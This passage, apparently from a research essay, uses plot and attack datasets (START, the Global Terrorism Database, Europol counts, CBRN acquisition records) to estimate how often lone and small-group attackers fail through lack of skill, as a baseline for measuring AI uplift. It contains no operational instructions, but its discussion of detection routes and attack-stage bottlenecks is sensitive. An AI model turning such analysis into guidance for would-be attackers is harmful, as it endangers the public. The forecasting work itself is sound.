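# Competence failures in lone-actor and small-group attacks as a baseline for AI uplift

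## Failed, foiled and completed attacks: the terms and the question

Many terrorist plots fail because the attackers are imprisoned, run out of money or change their minds. A competence failure is one caused instead by a lack of skill or knowledge, such as when an attacker makes a weapon that does not work because he doesn't know how to build it. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in competence failures because AI assistants now offer knowledge and step-by-step help to almost anyone. If an assistant made attackers more capable, how many more attacks would succeed, and how deadly would they be?

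The answer depends on why plots end without an attack today. If most collapse because the plotters lack the skill to carry them out, better help could turn many of them into attacks. If the police stop most plots, or the plotters lose heart, extra skill would change much less. The visible history is misleading because the public hears mainly about the attacks that took place. *Countering Terrorism* (Brookings, 2016), by the terrorism researchers Martha Crenshaw and Gary LaFree, starts from the observation that most attempts fail or are stopped, and calls the attacks that took place "the proverbial tip of the iceberg".

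### What counts as a failure

A plot is a plan for an attack towards which someone has taken at least one step, whether or not anyone carries it out. The most useful labels for how plots end come from START, a research consortium on terrorism based at the University of Maryland. For START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), Crenshaw and two colleagues sorted plots with four terms:

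- *Completed*: the perpetrators carried out their intended actions to the final stage, whether or not these had the intended physical effect.
- *Successful*: the planned physical act took place, whatever the number of deaths and whatever followed.
- *Failed*: the plot was unsuccessful because of something the would-be perpetrators did, either a mechanical mistake or a change of intention.
- *Foiled*: the plot was unsuccessful because someone else intervened, such as the police, an informant, a relative or a bystander.

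One plot can carry several of these labels. If someone plants a device that does not go off, the plot is both completed and failed. If a team carries out half of its attack before the police stop the rest, the plot is partly successful and partly foiled. START's data include a couple of plots with elements of success, failure and foiling. The percentages for the labels therefore may not add up to 100, and adding the "failed" column to the "foiled" column will count some plots twice.

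Other researchers classify plots differently. *American jihadi terrorism* (2016), which compares homicides with plots that killed nobody, puts failed and foiled plots into a single "unsuccessful" group. That is reasonable for a study of what separates deadly plots from the rest, but a study of competence most needs to tell failed plots from foiled ones.

START's definition of a "successful" attack does not depend on the number of deaths, so an attack that hurts nobody can qualify. The Homeland Security Institute's *Underlying Reasons for Success and Failure of Terrorist Attacks* (2007), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, judged success at three levels: immediate damage and casualties, disruption that lasts weeks or months, and lasting political, economic or psychological effects. An attack can succeed at one level and fail at another. For forecasting, it is cleaner to follow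 START and separate whether the act happened from its severity, which is usually counted in deaths.

### Four ways to fall short

A plot can stop short of its aim because the attackers lack skill, lack resources (money, materials, people), are detected, or abandon it. Plot attrition is the loss of plots at each stage between first intent and a completed attack. START distinguishes five such stages: communicating the intent, acquiring capability, practice and training, choosing a target and method, and implementation. Plotters do not always follow this order.

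| Why the plot ends | START's label | What better know-how could change |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Failed | The mistake itself |
| Detection | Foiled | Little, except where carelessness exposed the plot |
| Lack of resources | None of its own | Little, unless the plotters find a cheaper plan |
| Abandonment | Failed | Little, unless doubts about their own ability put the plotters off |

The cases are harder to classify than the table implies. START's "failed" category includes both attackers who made a mistake and attackers who walked away, and these have opposite implications for an assistant that supplies knowledge. The two groups also overlap, since some people presumably walk away because they realise they lack the skill. A plotter who cannot get materials may remain at the acquiring stage until the police arrive, and then be recorded as foiled.

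Detection causes the worst confusion, because attackers are often caught through their own clumsiness. The Homeland Security Institute concluded from eight case studies that even otherwise well-planned plots will fail if the attackers neglect secrecy. It held that security services cannot cause such lapses, but can create the conditions to exploit them. Attackers may also be detected through leakage, the disclosure of their views, intentions or plans to others before the attack. Tip-offs from the community or family started some of the American investigations START studied, though surveillance and informants started far more. Leakage may come from poor judgement, a wish for recognition or half-hearted commitment, and it is seldom clear from the case file which was responsible.

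According to the institute's report, it is not always clear why groups fail to carry out their attacks. Sometimes the cause seems to be bad luck, and sometimes the police or intelligence services clearly deserve the credit.

START relied on news reports, court documents and official statements, and acknowledges that these may leave out things intelligence agencies know. Prosecutors must show what defendants intended to do, but have less reason to establish whether they could have done it. Officials may also have an interest in making a plot look formidable. Dahl (2011) noted in *The Plots that Failed* that there had been little research on how and why plots are thwarted, and that organisations studying federal terrorism prosecutions considered the government's claims of foiled plots exaggerated. If those organisations are right, some foiled plots would never have become attacks.

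### Capability is relative to the task

In *Understanding Why Terrorist Operations Succeed or Fail*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson and Frelinger (2009) argue that success depends on the match or mismatch between three things: the group's capabilities and resources, the requirements of the operation it attempts, and the relevance and reliability of the security measures it faces. This is a better account than one that treats competence as a fixed trait of the attacker.

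The explanation has to include all three. A group that can carry out a simple armed attack may be unable to carry out one that requires laboratory work. A security measure matters only if it affects the method used, so good airport screening does not protect a railway station. If a relevant measure works half the time, the outcome depends partly on chance. On this view, attackers who fail may have chosen something too hard for them and might have succeeded at something easier, so their failure does not show that they were generally incompetent.

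Two attempts on London's transport system in July 2005 show how the framework can be used. The Homeland Security Institute compared the deadly attack of 7 July with another group's failed attempt two weeks later. Because the target system was the same, the first explanation to consider is a difference in the attackers' capabilities, and the institute suggested that the second group may have failed to learn from earlier operations. The comparison is only suggestive, because security may well have changed in those two weeks and two cases are too few to separate skill from luck.

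The framework also accounts for substitution, in which an attacker switches to another kind of weapon or target when difficulty changes. Attackers can switch to easier methods when security tightens, and they could switch to harder ones if help made those look feasible. The gap between ambition and ability is likely to be widest for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons because they are so technically demanding. In a companion paper, *Emerging Threats and Security Planning*, Jackson and Frelinger (2009) advise planners who face a long list of imagined novel attacks to set aside those that existing measures already cover and rank the rest by how easily attackers could carry them out. An AI assistant might move some methods up that ranking by making them easier and leave others where they were.

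A lone actor attacks without direction from an organisation, though some datasets also count groups of two or three as lone actors. A small group is a few people who plan together without a larger organisation running the attack. The distinction matters because a group can pool skills and money, but it also has more members who could reveal the plot.

### Expected harm

To get from single plots to a forecast, analysts multiply three factors:

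**expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity**

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, define three terms for catastrophic terrorism. The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try, the success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the size of the harm if it does. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm. This formula is close to an accounting identity, and it holds for any kind of attack as long as the analyst counts attempts, successes and harm consistently.

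The baseline is the rate of attempts, successes and deaths expected without the assistance under study. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with a tool, compared with the same person without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a ladder on which every actor has already built some rungs, AI adds a few, and others stay missing. A model that explains something the attacker already knew adds no uplift, even if the explanation looks dangerous. The baseline is hard to measure, and experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted on AI and biology pointed to uncertain data and the role of tacit knowledge, which is hands-on knowledge that people do not write down.

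Writing A, S and V for the three factors, with 0 for the baseline and 1 for the world with AI, the added harm is A₁S₁V₁ − A₀S₀V₀. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this subtraction for cyberattacks, and propose the same structure for biological ones, summing over the separate routes by which an attack could happen. Assistance can act on each factor:

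- It can raise the attempt rate if people who would otherwise have thought an attack beyond them now try.
- It can raise the success rate if plans improve and attackers make fewer mistakes.
- It can raise severity if attackers manage more destructive methods, or use familiar ones to greater effect.

Kempkey and colleagues judged that AI help with planning could plausibly raise the attempt and success rates in the near term but was unlikely to raise severity, because attackers must still obtain materials, build things and deploy them undetected. They expect increases in attempts, success and severity to become more likely as AI systems learn to carry out tasks and not only advise on them. They state that these judgements concern the direction of change and imply nothing about its size, so a "likely" increase could be tiny.

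If an attack has several necessary stages, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, given that the earlier ones went well. If one stage has probability *p*, help with that stage alone can multiply the overall success rate by at most 1/*p*. Perfect planning advice therefore adds little if planning is already easy, but help with a technical step that stops nearly everyone could multiply the success rate many times over. Anterola and colleagues, who use this chain for cyberattacks, acknowledge that their version ignores correlation between stages. Real plots surely have some, since people who are careful about one thing tend to be careful about others.

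The three factors also affect one another. People who attempt an attack only because of an assistant may be less able than those who would have tried anyway, so the attempt rate could rise while the average success rate falls. An attacker who switches to a more ambitious weapon raises the potential severity and probably lowers the odds of success.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) addresses some of this by splitting the factors further. It models epidemics that individuals or very small groups might cause, with separate estimates of how many people have the technical skill, how many of those would be caught or stopped, how many would try in a given year, and how many people would die. Because the estimates are separate, a reader who doubts the result can see which one to dispute. In the central AI scenario, a larger share of people have the skill and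 people without a biology doctorate are more inclined to try, but the chance of being caught and the deaths per epidemic don't change.

Baseline figures usually come from a reference class, a set of past events used to estimate the probability of a new one. The choice of class matters most for estimates of severity. Mass-casualty attacks are extremely rare, so the average number of deaths depends heavily on whether the class includes an event like the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people.

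### Why an early arrest hides competence

The past success rate depends on whether foiled plots are counted. Suppose, with invented figures, that police foiled 80 of 100 recorded plots, 12 failed through the attackers' own mistakes and 8 succeeded. The success rate is 8 per cent across all the plots and 40 per cent across the 20 that nobody interrupted.

Either figure can go into the formula if the attempt rate counts the same kind of event. For example, 100 plots at 8 per cent and 20 uninterrupted attempts at 40 per cent both give 8 attacks. Multiplying 100 plots by 40 per cent gives 40 attacks, 32 more than took place. This mistake is easy to make when one number comes from a plot dataset and the other from a database of attacks.

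Neither figure measures how many of the 100 plots would have succeeded if no one had intervened. The share could be anywhere from 8 per cent, if all 80 foiled plots were hopeless, to 88 per cent, if all of them would have succeeded. An arrest ends a plot before the plotters' skill is tested, so coding the records more carefully cannot show whether it would have succeeded. Even so, help that corrected every mistake would add at most 12 attacks to the 8 in this example, unless it also drew in new plotters or changed the odds of being caught.

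The 40 per cent would be a fair guess for the foiled plots if the police stopped plots regardless of the attackers' skill, but there are two reasons to doubt that they do. First, careless plotters are easier to catch, so those who get through may be more skilled than average, and 40 per cent would then be too high for the whole population. Second, elaborate plots need more time, people and materials, which gives the authorities more to notice. The attacks that get through may then be mostly simple ones, whose success rate may be a poor guide to complex methods. START's data fit the second reason, as bombings were more common among the foiled plots and armed assaults were more common among the successful ones.

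Early arrests make the problem severe. The Homeland Security Institute found that most foiled plots end before execution and that the authorities rarely catch terrorists in the act, except when equipment fails. It chose its eight cases because they were instructive, so they cannot establish a rate. But START studied a far larger set and also found that the authorities intercepted most foiled American plots at a very early stage.

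Some of the other plots continued because the authorities let them. In most of the plots that police knew about from the first expression of intent but stopped only at the final act, undercover officers had supplied inert weapons and waited for the suspect to collect or use them. These cases are fairly good evidence of willingness but almost no evidence of skill, because the officers did the part that would have tested it. Critics who allege entrapment doubt whether some of these plots would have existed without the officers.

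## Databases of attacks that were carried out or attempted

One way to avoid the problem of early arrests is to count only plots that reached an attempt. The largest collection of such events is the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), maintained by START, which holds more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. Researchers calculate high success rates from it, but these are due more to which events it includes than to attackers' skill.

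### How START builds the database

START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) describes a database compiled by several organizations. From 1970 to 1997, the Pinkerton Global Intelligence Service, a private security agency, recorded attacks on index cards as they were reported, to help American businesses judge risk. Two research institutes gathered the cases from 1998 to October 2011, some of them years after the attacks, and START's own staff have gathered the cases since then. The cards for 1993 were lost before START received them. Its researchers could find sources for only about 15 per cent of that year's estimated attacks, so they leave the year out.

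START now begins with more than a million news articles a day. Software filters these by keyword and removes duplicates and articles that look irrelevant. Researchers then read the remaining 8,000 to 16,000 articles a month and code each attack by hand. Gary LaFree, who led the team that created the GTD, explained in Diplomatic Courier in 2016 that people still have to read the articles because keywords are unreliable. "Blast" is one of the best search words, but it also brings in ice hockey reports, and "terror" is a poor one because journalists often use it to say that an event was not terrorism. START includes an attack only if at least one independent, high-quality source documents it, so the database probably misses more attacks in places with little independent press.

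START includes an event only if it is intentional, involves violence or the immediate threat of it, and is carried out by someone other than a state. The event must also meet at least two of three further criteria: it has a political, economic, religious or social goal, it is intended to coerce or send a message to a wider audience, and it falls outside legitimate warfare. START generally includes doubtful cases but flags them so that users can remove them.

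Changes in who collected the data left breaks in the Global Terrorism Database (GTD). START's *Using GTD* warns that differences in the number of attacks before and after the start of 1998, April 2008 and the start of 2012 come at least partly from changes in method. A trend fitted through 2012 would therefore partly reflect better software rather than a change in the number of attacks.

The GTD stops at 2020. According to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the project lost its funding after collecting part of the data for 2021. It was still START's most-accessed dataset in 2025 (START 2025). But ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so the GTD covers only the period before AI assistants and cannot show whether anything changed afterwards.

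### What counts as an attempt, and as a success

START includes an attack only if the attackers were "out the door", meaning on their way to carry it out. Planning, reconnaissance and buying supplies do not qualify, so the database includes failed attacks but not foiled or failed plots. This rule suits a database built from news reports, because an attempt usually produces a public event, while a plan that someone quietly drops may leave no trace. However, much plot attrition happens before attackers set out, so the database misses it.

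START then codes each attack as successful or unsuccessful. As in START's plot study, the test is whether the act took place, but the details vary by type of attack:

- A bombing succeeds if the device goes off, even if it misses its target.
- An armed assault succeeds if the attackers hit a person or property.
- An attack on a building or other facility succeeds if it causes damage.
- A hijacking or hostage-taking succeeds if the attackers gain control at any point.
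- An assassination succeeds only if the intended target dies, however many other people the attackers kill.
- An unarmed assault, the category that takes in chemical, biological and radiological attacks, succeeds only if it injures someone.

The bar for success is thus lower for some methods than for others. A bomb that goes off in an empty building counts as a success, but a chemical attack that hurts nobody does not. START also gives the same "unsuccessful" code to a bomber whose device did not go off and to a gunman whom police caught on the way, although the gunman's plot may have been perfectly competent.

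About 89 per cent of the 181,691 attacks from 1970 to 2017 are coded as successful, according to an anonymous online dashboard, *Global Terrorism 1970–2017*. The dashboard uses START's own coding but wrongly describes success as achieving the attacker's objective.

The 89 per cent figure is a poor estimate of a lone attacker's odds of success in Europe or America. It covers only people who got as far as setting out, so a forecaster should apply it to the number of such people, not the number of plots. Devices that fail are also less likely to make the news than those that go off, so the database probably misses some failures. START counts four truck bombs that explode in different parts of a city as four incidents, so one capable cell can add four successes. Many of the attackers also belonged to armed organisations fighting in wars. About a third of the incidents took place in the Middle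 East, and LaFree noted that Iraq, Nigeria, Afghanistan, Pakistan and Syria accounted for 78 per cent of the deaths in 2014.

### How many attacks kill anyone

Most attacks that count as successful kill nobody. For a model of epidemic terrorism, Righetti put the share of attacks in the Global Terrorism Database (GTD) that caused any deaths at 25 per cent in Europe (about 5,500 of 21,500) and 11 per cent in the United States (about 300 of 3,000 after rounding). Righetti reasoned that, if most attackers were trying to kill, these shares would suggest fairly poor planning.

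The low American share could reflect a preference for arson and sabotage as much as a lack of skill. Many attackers aim at property, and an arsonist who burns an empty office at night may have done what he set out to do. Using the share to measure competence would require knowing whether each attacker meant to kill, which the figures don't include.

START's newer American database is wider in scope, covering premeditated hate crimes, violence in schools and workplaces, and public mass violence as well as terrorism. Kane (2026), in *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States*, summarised 2,976 events from 2023 to 2025. In 781 of them, or 26.2 per cent, someone was hurt or killed, and 491 victims died in all, according to START's *June News*. The 26.2 per cent is not comparable with Righetti's 11 per cent, because it counts injuries as well as deaths and its total includes foiled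 plots.

The share of events that caused casualties depends heavily on whether the total includes foiled plots. HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S* gives the foiled share as 42.3 per cent. If none of the foiled plots hurt anyone, about 45 per cent of the remaining events caused casualties. The new series also covers only the United States and begins in January 2023, so no START series spans the arrival of AI assistants.

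### Europol's yearly counts

Europol, the EU's police agency, counts completed, failed and foiled attacks separately. Member states reported 45 attacks in 2025, of which 22 were completed, 3 failed and 20 were foiled, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026). In 2024 they reported 58, of which 34 were completed, 5 failed and 19 were foiled, according to the *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025).

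These reports allow a rough update of Righetti's share for Europe. Completed attacks killed six people in 2025 and five in 2024, so at most 6 of 22 completed attacks were deadly in 2025 (27 per cent) and at most 5 of 34 in 2024 (15 per cent). These figures are consistent with a share of a quarter or less, though the EU is smaller than the GTD's Europe and the counts are tiny.

Adding up the three years in the latest report gives a picture that depends heavily on the attackers' ideology:

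| Type of terrorism, 2023–2025 | Completed | Failed | Foiled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jihadist | 20 | 0 | 42 | 62 |
| Right-wing | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Left-wing and anarchist | 51 | 13 | 1 | 65 |
| Ethno-nationalist and separatist | 74 | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| Other or unspecified | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| All | 154 | 17 | 52 | 223 |

Excluding foiled attacks, 154 of 171 (90 per cent) were completed, very close to the GTD's 89 per cent. I would not rely on this agreement, because the separatist row includes 70 attacks that France reported together for 2023, 26 of which took place in 2021 and 2022. Excluding both foiled and separatist attacks, 82 per cent were completed.

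The jihadist row has the most bearing on competence. Over three years, member states reported no failed jihadist attacks but 42 foiled ones. One explanation is that attackers who evade the police now mostly choose methods that leave little to go wrong. In 2025, lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, and 9 of those 12 used a bladed weapon. Another explanation is that plots by incompetent attackers are recorded as foiled. In September 2025, Belgian police detected two young men who were still trying to learn how to make explosives for an attack on a public figure. The police stopped the plot, but the men also seem to have lacked the necessary skill. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the counts are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

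Left-wing and anarchist attackers account for 13 of the 17 failures, and Europol says that they mainly target buildings and vehicles. In 2025 they carried out 11 attacks without any victims. With better know-how, they might have completed more such attacks without adding any deaths.

The coding is uneven because Europol relies on what each member state classifies as terrorism under its own law. The counts also exclude violent extremism. The record of 74 completed separatist attacks and no failures is hard to accept as a measure of skill. In May 2025, French police arrested several people on suspicion of carrying out, or attempting to carry out, explosive or arson attacks in Corsica in October 2023, so some of those attempts may well have failed without entering the figures. Arrests also do not correspond one-to-one with foiled attacks. In 2025, police in the EU arrested 53 people on suspicion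 of preparing a jihadist attack, while member states reported 15 foiled jihadist attacks. Some of those arrests must concern the same plot, and others may concern plots too vague for a member state to report.

### A few attacks cause many of the deaths

Severity, the last factor in the formula for expected harm, is much harder to estimate than whether an attack happened or whether it killed anyone, because deaths per attack follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Most attacks kill few people or none, and a handful account for most of the deaths.

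Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied attacks worldwide since 1968 and found that the frequency of attacks falls as a power of their severity. For the larger attacks, those with roughly ten deaths or more, the probability that an attack kills at least *x* people is

**P(X ≥ x) ∝ x^−(α−1), with α about 2.4.**

With that exponent, attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size contributes about 40 per cent as many deaths as the step below it. Within this upper range, the deadliest tenth of attacks would account for about half of all deaths and the deadliest hundredth for about a quarter. The pattern held when attacks were separated by type of weapon and by the economic development of the country attacked.

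A power law with an exponent between 2 and 3 has a finite average but infinite variance, so the average of a sample approaches the true average very slowly. With α at 2.4, four times as much data reduces the typical error by only about a third, instead of the usual half. The true variance is finite because there is a limit to how many people an attack can kill, but that limit is so far above anything in the data that it barely speeds this up.

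The GTD lists about 3,000 attacks in the United States over half a century, so the deaths of 11 September 2001 alone raise the average number of deaths per attack by about one.

*Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) estimates how likely an attack as deadly as 11 September was, using 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The death toll on 11 September was nearly six times that of the next largest attack in the data. Clauset and Woodard fitted several candidate curves to the upper tail and resampled the data many times to see how much the fits moved. They found an 11 to 35 per cent chance that a history like this one would contain at least one attack as deadly. The attack was therefore unlikely, but not so exceptional that forecasters should treat it as a freak event. The estimate held up when they used only attacks up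 to 1998.

The width of the range is as informative as its position, because several curves fit past attacks about equally well but diverge for very large attacks, where there are almost no observations. An analyst estimating expected deaths from such attacks has to choose among the curves largely on judgement.

Short series are even worse. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counted 58 attacks and disrupted plots in 2024 and 74 in 2025, an increase of 27 per cent. Deaths went from 8 to 50. Worldwide, according to the key findings of the Global Terrorism Index that Human Progress reproduced, deaths fell by 28 per cent in 2025 to 5,582, while deaths in Western countries rose by 280 per cent to 57. (The index once used the GTD. Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) now uses a commercial database, Dragonfly's TerrorismTracker,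 so its longer trends need care as well.)

Jumps of this size happen without any change in what attackers can do, so a single bad year or a run of quiet years would be only weak evidence about whether AI assistance had made attacks deadlier. The attackers in Paris in November 2015 killed 130 people, more than twenty years of EU deaths at the 2025 rate. Changes in the number of attempts, or in the share that succeed, should be easier to detect because no single event can dominate them.

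### Attempts to acquire CBRN weapons

The attack databases contain very little data on CBRN weapons. Only 433 of the 181,691 GTD attacks up to 2017, or 0.24 per cent, involved CBRN technology, according to *Breaking taboos*, a study of why insurgents pursue such weapons. START therefore keeps a separate Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, which includes plots and attempts to obtain a weapon as well as attacks. It now holds 593 events from 1990 to 2024, according to START's *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite*.

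Righetti counted 581 attempts to acquire a CBRN weapon in it, of which 263 succeeded, or 45 per cent. Individuals succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts, and 26 of 130 attempts to obtain biological agents succeeded. For individuals seeking biological agents the figure was 10 of 48. Subtracting these counts from one another fills in the rest of the table:

| Attempts that succeeded | Biological agents | Other CBRN | All |
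|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 10 of 48 (21%) | 11 of 34 (32%) | 21 of 82 (26%) |
| Everyone else | 16 of 82 (20%) | 226 of 417 (54%) | 242 of 499 (48%) |
| All | 26 of 130 (20%) | 237 of 451 (53%) | 263 of 581 (45%) |

Individuals succeeded much less often than everyone else overall, which fits the idea that a lone person lacks the skills and money of a group. But part of the gap arises because individuals more often sought biological agents, which are hard for anyone to get. For those agents, the two success rates were nearly the same. Outside biology, individuals succeeded in 32 per cent of attempts and everyone else in 54 per cent, though the figure for individuals is based on 34 attempts.

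The sample is small, so by the usual methods 10 successes in 48 attempts are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 12 to 34 per cent. An older count, Carus (2001), gives a much higher rate from even fewer cases. Righetti cites it as finding 14 twentieth-century cases of terrorists interested in biological weapons, and in 8 of them the terrorists acquired the weapons. That is 57 per cent, with a plausible range of roughly 33 to 79, and Righetti regards it as an overestimate.

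All of these rates are probably too high, as Righetti points out, because successes are easier to observe than attempts. Someone who gives up after a few weeks without progress may never be noticed. Suppose, for illustration, that every successful acquisition came to light but only half of the unsuccessful attempts did. The overall rate would then fall from 45 to 29 per cent, and the rate for individuals seeking biological agents from 21 to 12 per cent. People who obtained a weapon and quietly kept it would also go unrecorded, which would make the rates too low, but they are presumably much rarer than people who tried and gave up.

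START's coding rules add to the problem. War on the Rocks, describing an earlier version of the data that covered 1990 to 2013, explained that any use of an agent counts as an attack and presumes that the attacker had acquired it. Of 88 American events, 47 were attacks, 6 were possession without an attack, and 35 were plots or unsuccessful attempts to acquire an agent. Most of the recorded acquisitions are therefore in the data because someone used the weapon. People who get a CBRN weapon and never use it are the least likely to be noticed, so these figures don't show that nearly everyone who gets one goes on to use it.

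To cause mass casualties, an attacker who has acquired a weapon must still keep the material usable, deliver it and avoid arrest, and the acquisition counts don't measure how well people manage those stages. NDU Press (2018) reported more than 517 cases since 1990 in which non-state actors pursued CBRN weapons or attempted to use them. Many of these actors apparently hoped for mass destruction, but the report judged that none had achieved it. The closest cases included the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 12 people.

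The 318 unsuccessful attempts in Righetti's count, like the GTD's unsuccessful attacks, failed for various reasons, including lack of skill. The 55 per cent that failed to get a weapon is therefore at most an upper limit on how often lack of skill stopped the recorded attempts.

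## Datasets that include foiled plots

Plot datasets fill part of the gap left by the Global Terrorism Database because they cover plots from an earlier point, the first concrete step towards an attack. They are small, but researchers can use them to count how many plots other people stopped and how many failed through the plotters' own mistakes.

The set of 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017 is the most useful dataset for studying competence because START coded failure and foiling separately.

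### What became of 121 American plots

START published its results as overlapping totals, but these are enough to work out how many plots had each combination of outcomes:

| Outcome | Plots |
|---|---|
| Successful only | 15 |
| Partly successful, partly foiled | 7 |
| Partly successful, partly failed | 1 |
| Partly successful, partly failed and partly foiled | 2 |
| Failed only | 6 |
| Failed and foiled | 7 |
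| Foiled only | 83 |
| Total | 121 |

The figure of 83 is the total minus the other rows. As a check, the four rows that involve foiling add up to 99 plots, or 82 per cent, which matches the share that START reports as foiled completely or in part. At least part of the attack succeeded in 25 plots (21 per cent), and the plotters' own failure contributed to the outcome in 16 (13 per cent).

Those 16 are not all competence failures, because START's label also covers plotters who changed their minds. Dahl counted the two separately in a set of 176 unsuccessful plots against Americans, at home and abroad, from 1987 to October 2010. Outside forces thwarted 128 of them, 15 reached an attempt and failed in the execution, the plotters called off 9, and the cause of the other 24 was unclear. If START's 16 failures divide in the same proportion, about 10 were failures in execution and 6 were changes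 of mind. This split is rough because Dahl's set includes overseas plots and counts an attack as unsuccessful if it killed none of its targets and did no significant damage, even if START would call it a success. Dahl also suspected that plotters call off more plots than become known.

With policing unchanged, removing every recorded failure would have added 6 to 13 plots to the 25 that had some success. The higher number assumes that the 7 plots coded as both failed and foiled would have gone ahead.

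### How early the authorities knew

START had enough information on 114 plots to determine when the authorities discovered them and how far they progressed. The authorities knew about 61 (54 per cent) from when the plotters first communicated their intent. Of these, 13 ended at that stage, 21 ended while the plotters were trying to acquire the means, and one ended during training. Another 14 continued until the plotters had laid out a plan, and 12 reached the final act.

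The authorities discovered another 20 plots at a later stage of preparation, 30 only as the attackers carried them out, and 3 afterwards. Forty-two plots reached the final stage, but the authorities had been following 12 of those from the beginning. In the other 30, about a quarter of all the plots, the attackers reached the final stage with nobody already watching them. Only these 30 are much of a test of what the attackers could do by themselves.

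Surveillance (36 per cent of foiled plots) and informants (29 per cent) were the main routes to disruption. Tip-offs from the community accounted for 14 per cent, intervention in the field for 13, separate investigations for 4 and tip-offs from relatives for 3. The percentages are consistent with a total of 94 plots. Dahl's domestic cases show a similar pattern. Of the 89 plots that the authorities thwarted inside the United States, human intelligence (informants, undercover agents or tips from the public) helped to stop 66, and intercepted communications helped to stop 11. Five came to light because the plotters made threats or announced their plans, an extreme form of leakage.

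How far a plot gets therefore depends partly on when the police choose to end it. Dahl describes a group that planned to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey. A shop assistant reported a video of the men training, and the FBI placed two informants among them and watched for 15 months. It arrested them when two of the men tried to buy machine guns from one of the informants. Dahl thought that a few years earlier, when officials were anxious to move quickly, the FBI might have arrested them soon after seeing the video. The plot would then have entered the data as one stopped at a very early stage.

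Informants and undercover agents also change the plots themselves. *American jihadi terrorism* reports that 42 per cent of unsuccessful plots from 1990 to 2014 involved federal undercover agents and more than 64 per cent involved confidential informants. It describes sting operations in which FBI agents contact suspects and offer help and guidance in planning an attack. One student who had an informant among his online friends talked of bombing the Los Angeles subway, then dropped the idea after the unrelated arrest of another plotter. He was later arrested on his way to join fighters in Syria, and said that he would not have tried to travel without the informant's encouragement. Such plots are hard to classify as foiled, abandoned or never serious.

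Sting cases matter for AI uplift because the suspects were willing to act and accepted the means from someone else. Some presumably could not have obtained or built a weapon alone, and a capable assistant would make the most difference to them. Others may just have taken the easier option when an officer offered it, and the records don't separate the two groups.

### How many of the foiled plots would have failed anyway?

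The table gives bounds on the share of the 121 plots that would have failed, wholly or partly, if nobody had stepped in. The lower bound is the 16 plots (13 per cent) with a recorded failure. The upper bound is 99 plots (82 per cent), which assumes that all 83 plots that were only foiled would also have failed. (The number of foiled plots is also 99, but this is a coincidence.) The upper bound rises to 106 plots (88 per cent) if the foiled part of the 7 partly successful plots would have failed too.

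Writing *f* for the share of the 83 that would have failed, the overall share is

**(16 + 83*f*) / 121.**

An obvious way to estimate *f* is to look at the plots that nobody interrupted. Of these 22 plots, 15 succeeded, 6 failed and 1 partly succeeded, so 7 (32 per cent) failed at least in part. Using that share for *f* gives an overall rate of 35 per cent.

I would not apply the 32 per cent to the other 83. Even if the two groups were alike, 7 out of 22 is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 16 to 53 per cent. The groups also differ. Of the 114 plots whose stage START could identify, 44 ended while the plotters were only talking or looking for a weapon, and some of those plotters would never have found one. The 12 that reached the final act while the authorities watched were mostly stings, which provide almost no evidence of skill. Bombings were also more common among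 the foiled plots, and an attacker has more to get wrong with a bomb than with a gun.

These considerations suggest that *f* is higher than 32 per cent, but there is evidence on the other side. The police may put most effort into the plotters they consider most dangerous. Petter Nesser, who built a chronology of European jihadist plots at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, reported in a keynote published as the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots* that foreign fighters were involved in 6 of 39 attacks by followers of Islamic State in Europe from 2014 to 2017, and in 20 of 81 cases when foiled plots were included. Foreign fighters were therefore involved in 14 of the 42 foiled plots, or 33 per cent, compared with 15 per cent of the attacks. If fighting abroad teaches useful skills, the foiled plots involved skilled people more often than the attacks did.

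American data lean the other way. *American jihadi terrorism* found that, excluding the 2002 Washington sniper killings, 38 per cent of deadly attacks involved someone who had travelled abroad to fight or train, against 23 per cent of unsuccessful plots, but the difference was not statistically significant. The unsuccessful plotters were also less likely than the killers to have been to college and more likely to have been arrested before. The study suggests that the plotters may have lacked knowledge and skill, or that they may have lacked the opportunities and resources for attacks on the scale they wanted. Only the first explanation would make the plots competence failures. The study concludes that there are reasons to doubt that the two groups are the same kind of people.

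### Europe gives a much higher failure rate

START's project also collected 314 plots in allied countries. Its published brief reports that surveillance was the most frequent route to disruption there too, and that the number of plots rose steeply after 2010, but it breaks down outcomes only for the American plots. Jordan's (2012) *Analysis of Jihadi Terrorism Incidents in Western Europe, 2001–2010* counted 85 incidents. The police disrupted 63 (74 per cent), 19 failed and 3 were carried out.

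By chance, 22 incidents again got past the police, but here 19 of the 22 failed, or 86 per cent against START's 32. If 86 per cent of START's foiled plots would have failed, the overall rate for the 121 would be 72 per cent. The gap between the two studies has several sources:

- Jordan set a stricter standard. A woman who stabbed a British member of parliament counts as a failure because he survived, whereas START asks only whether the planned act took place.
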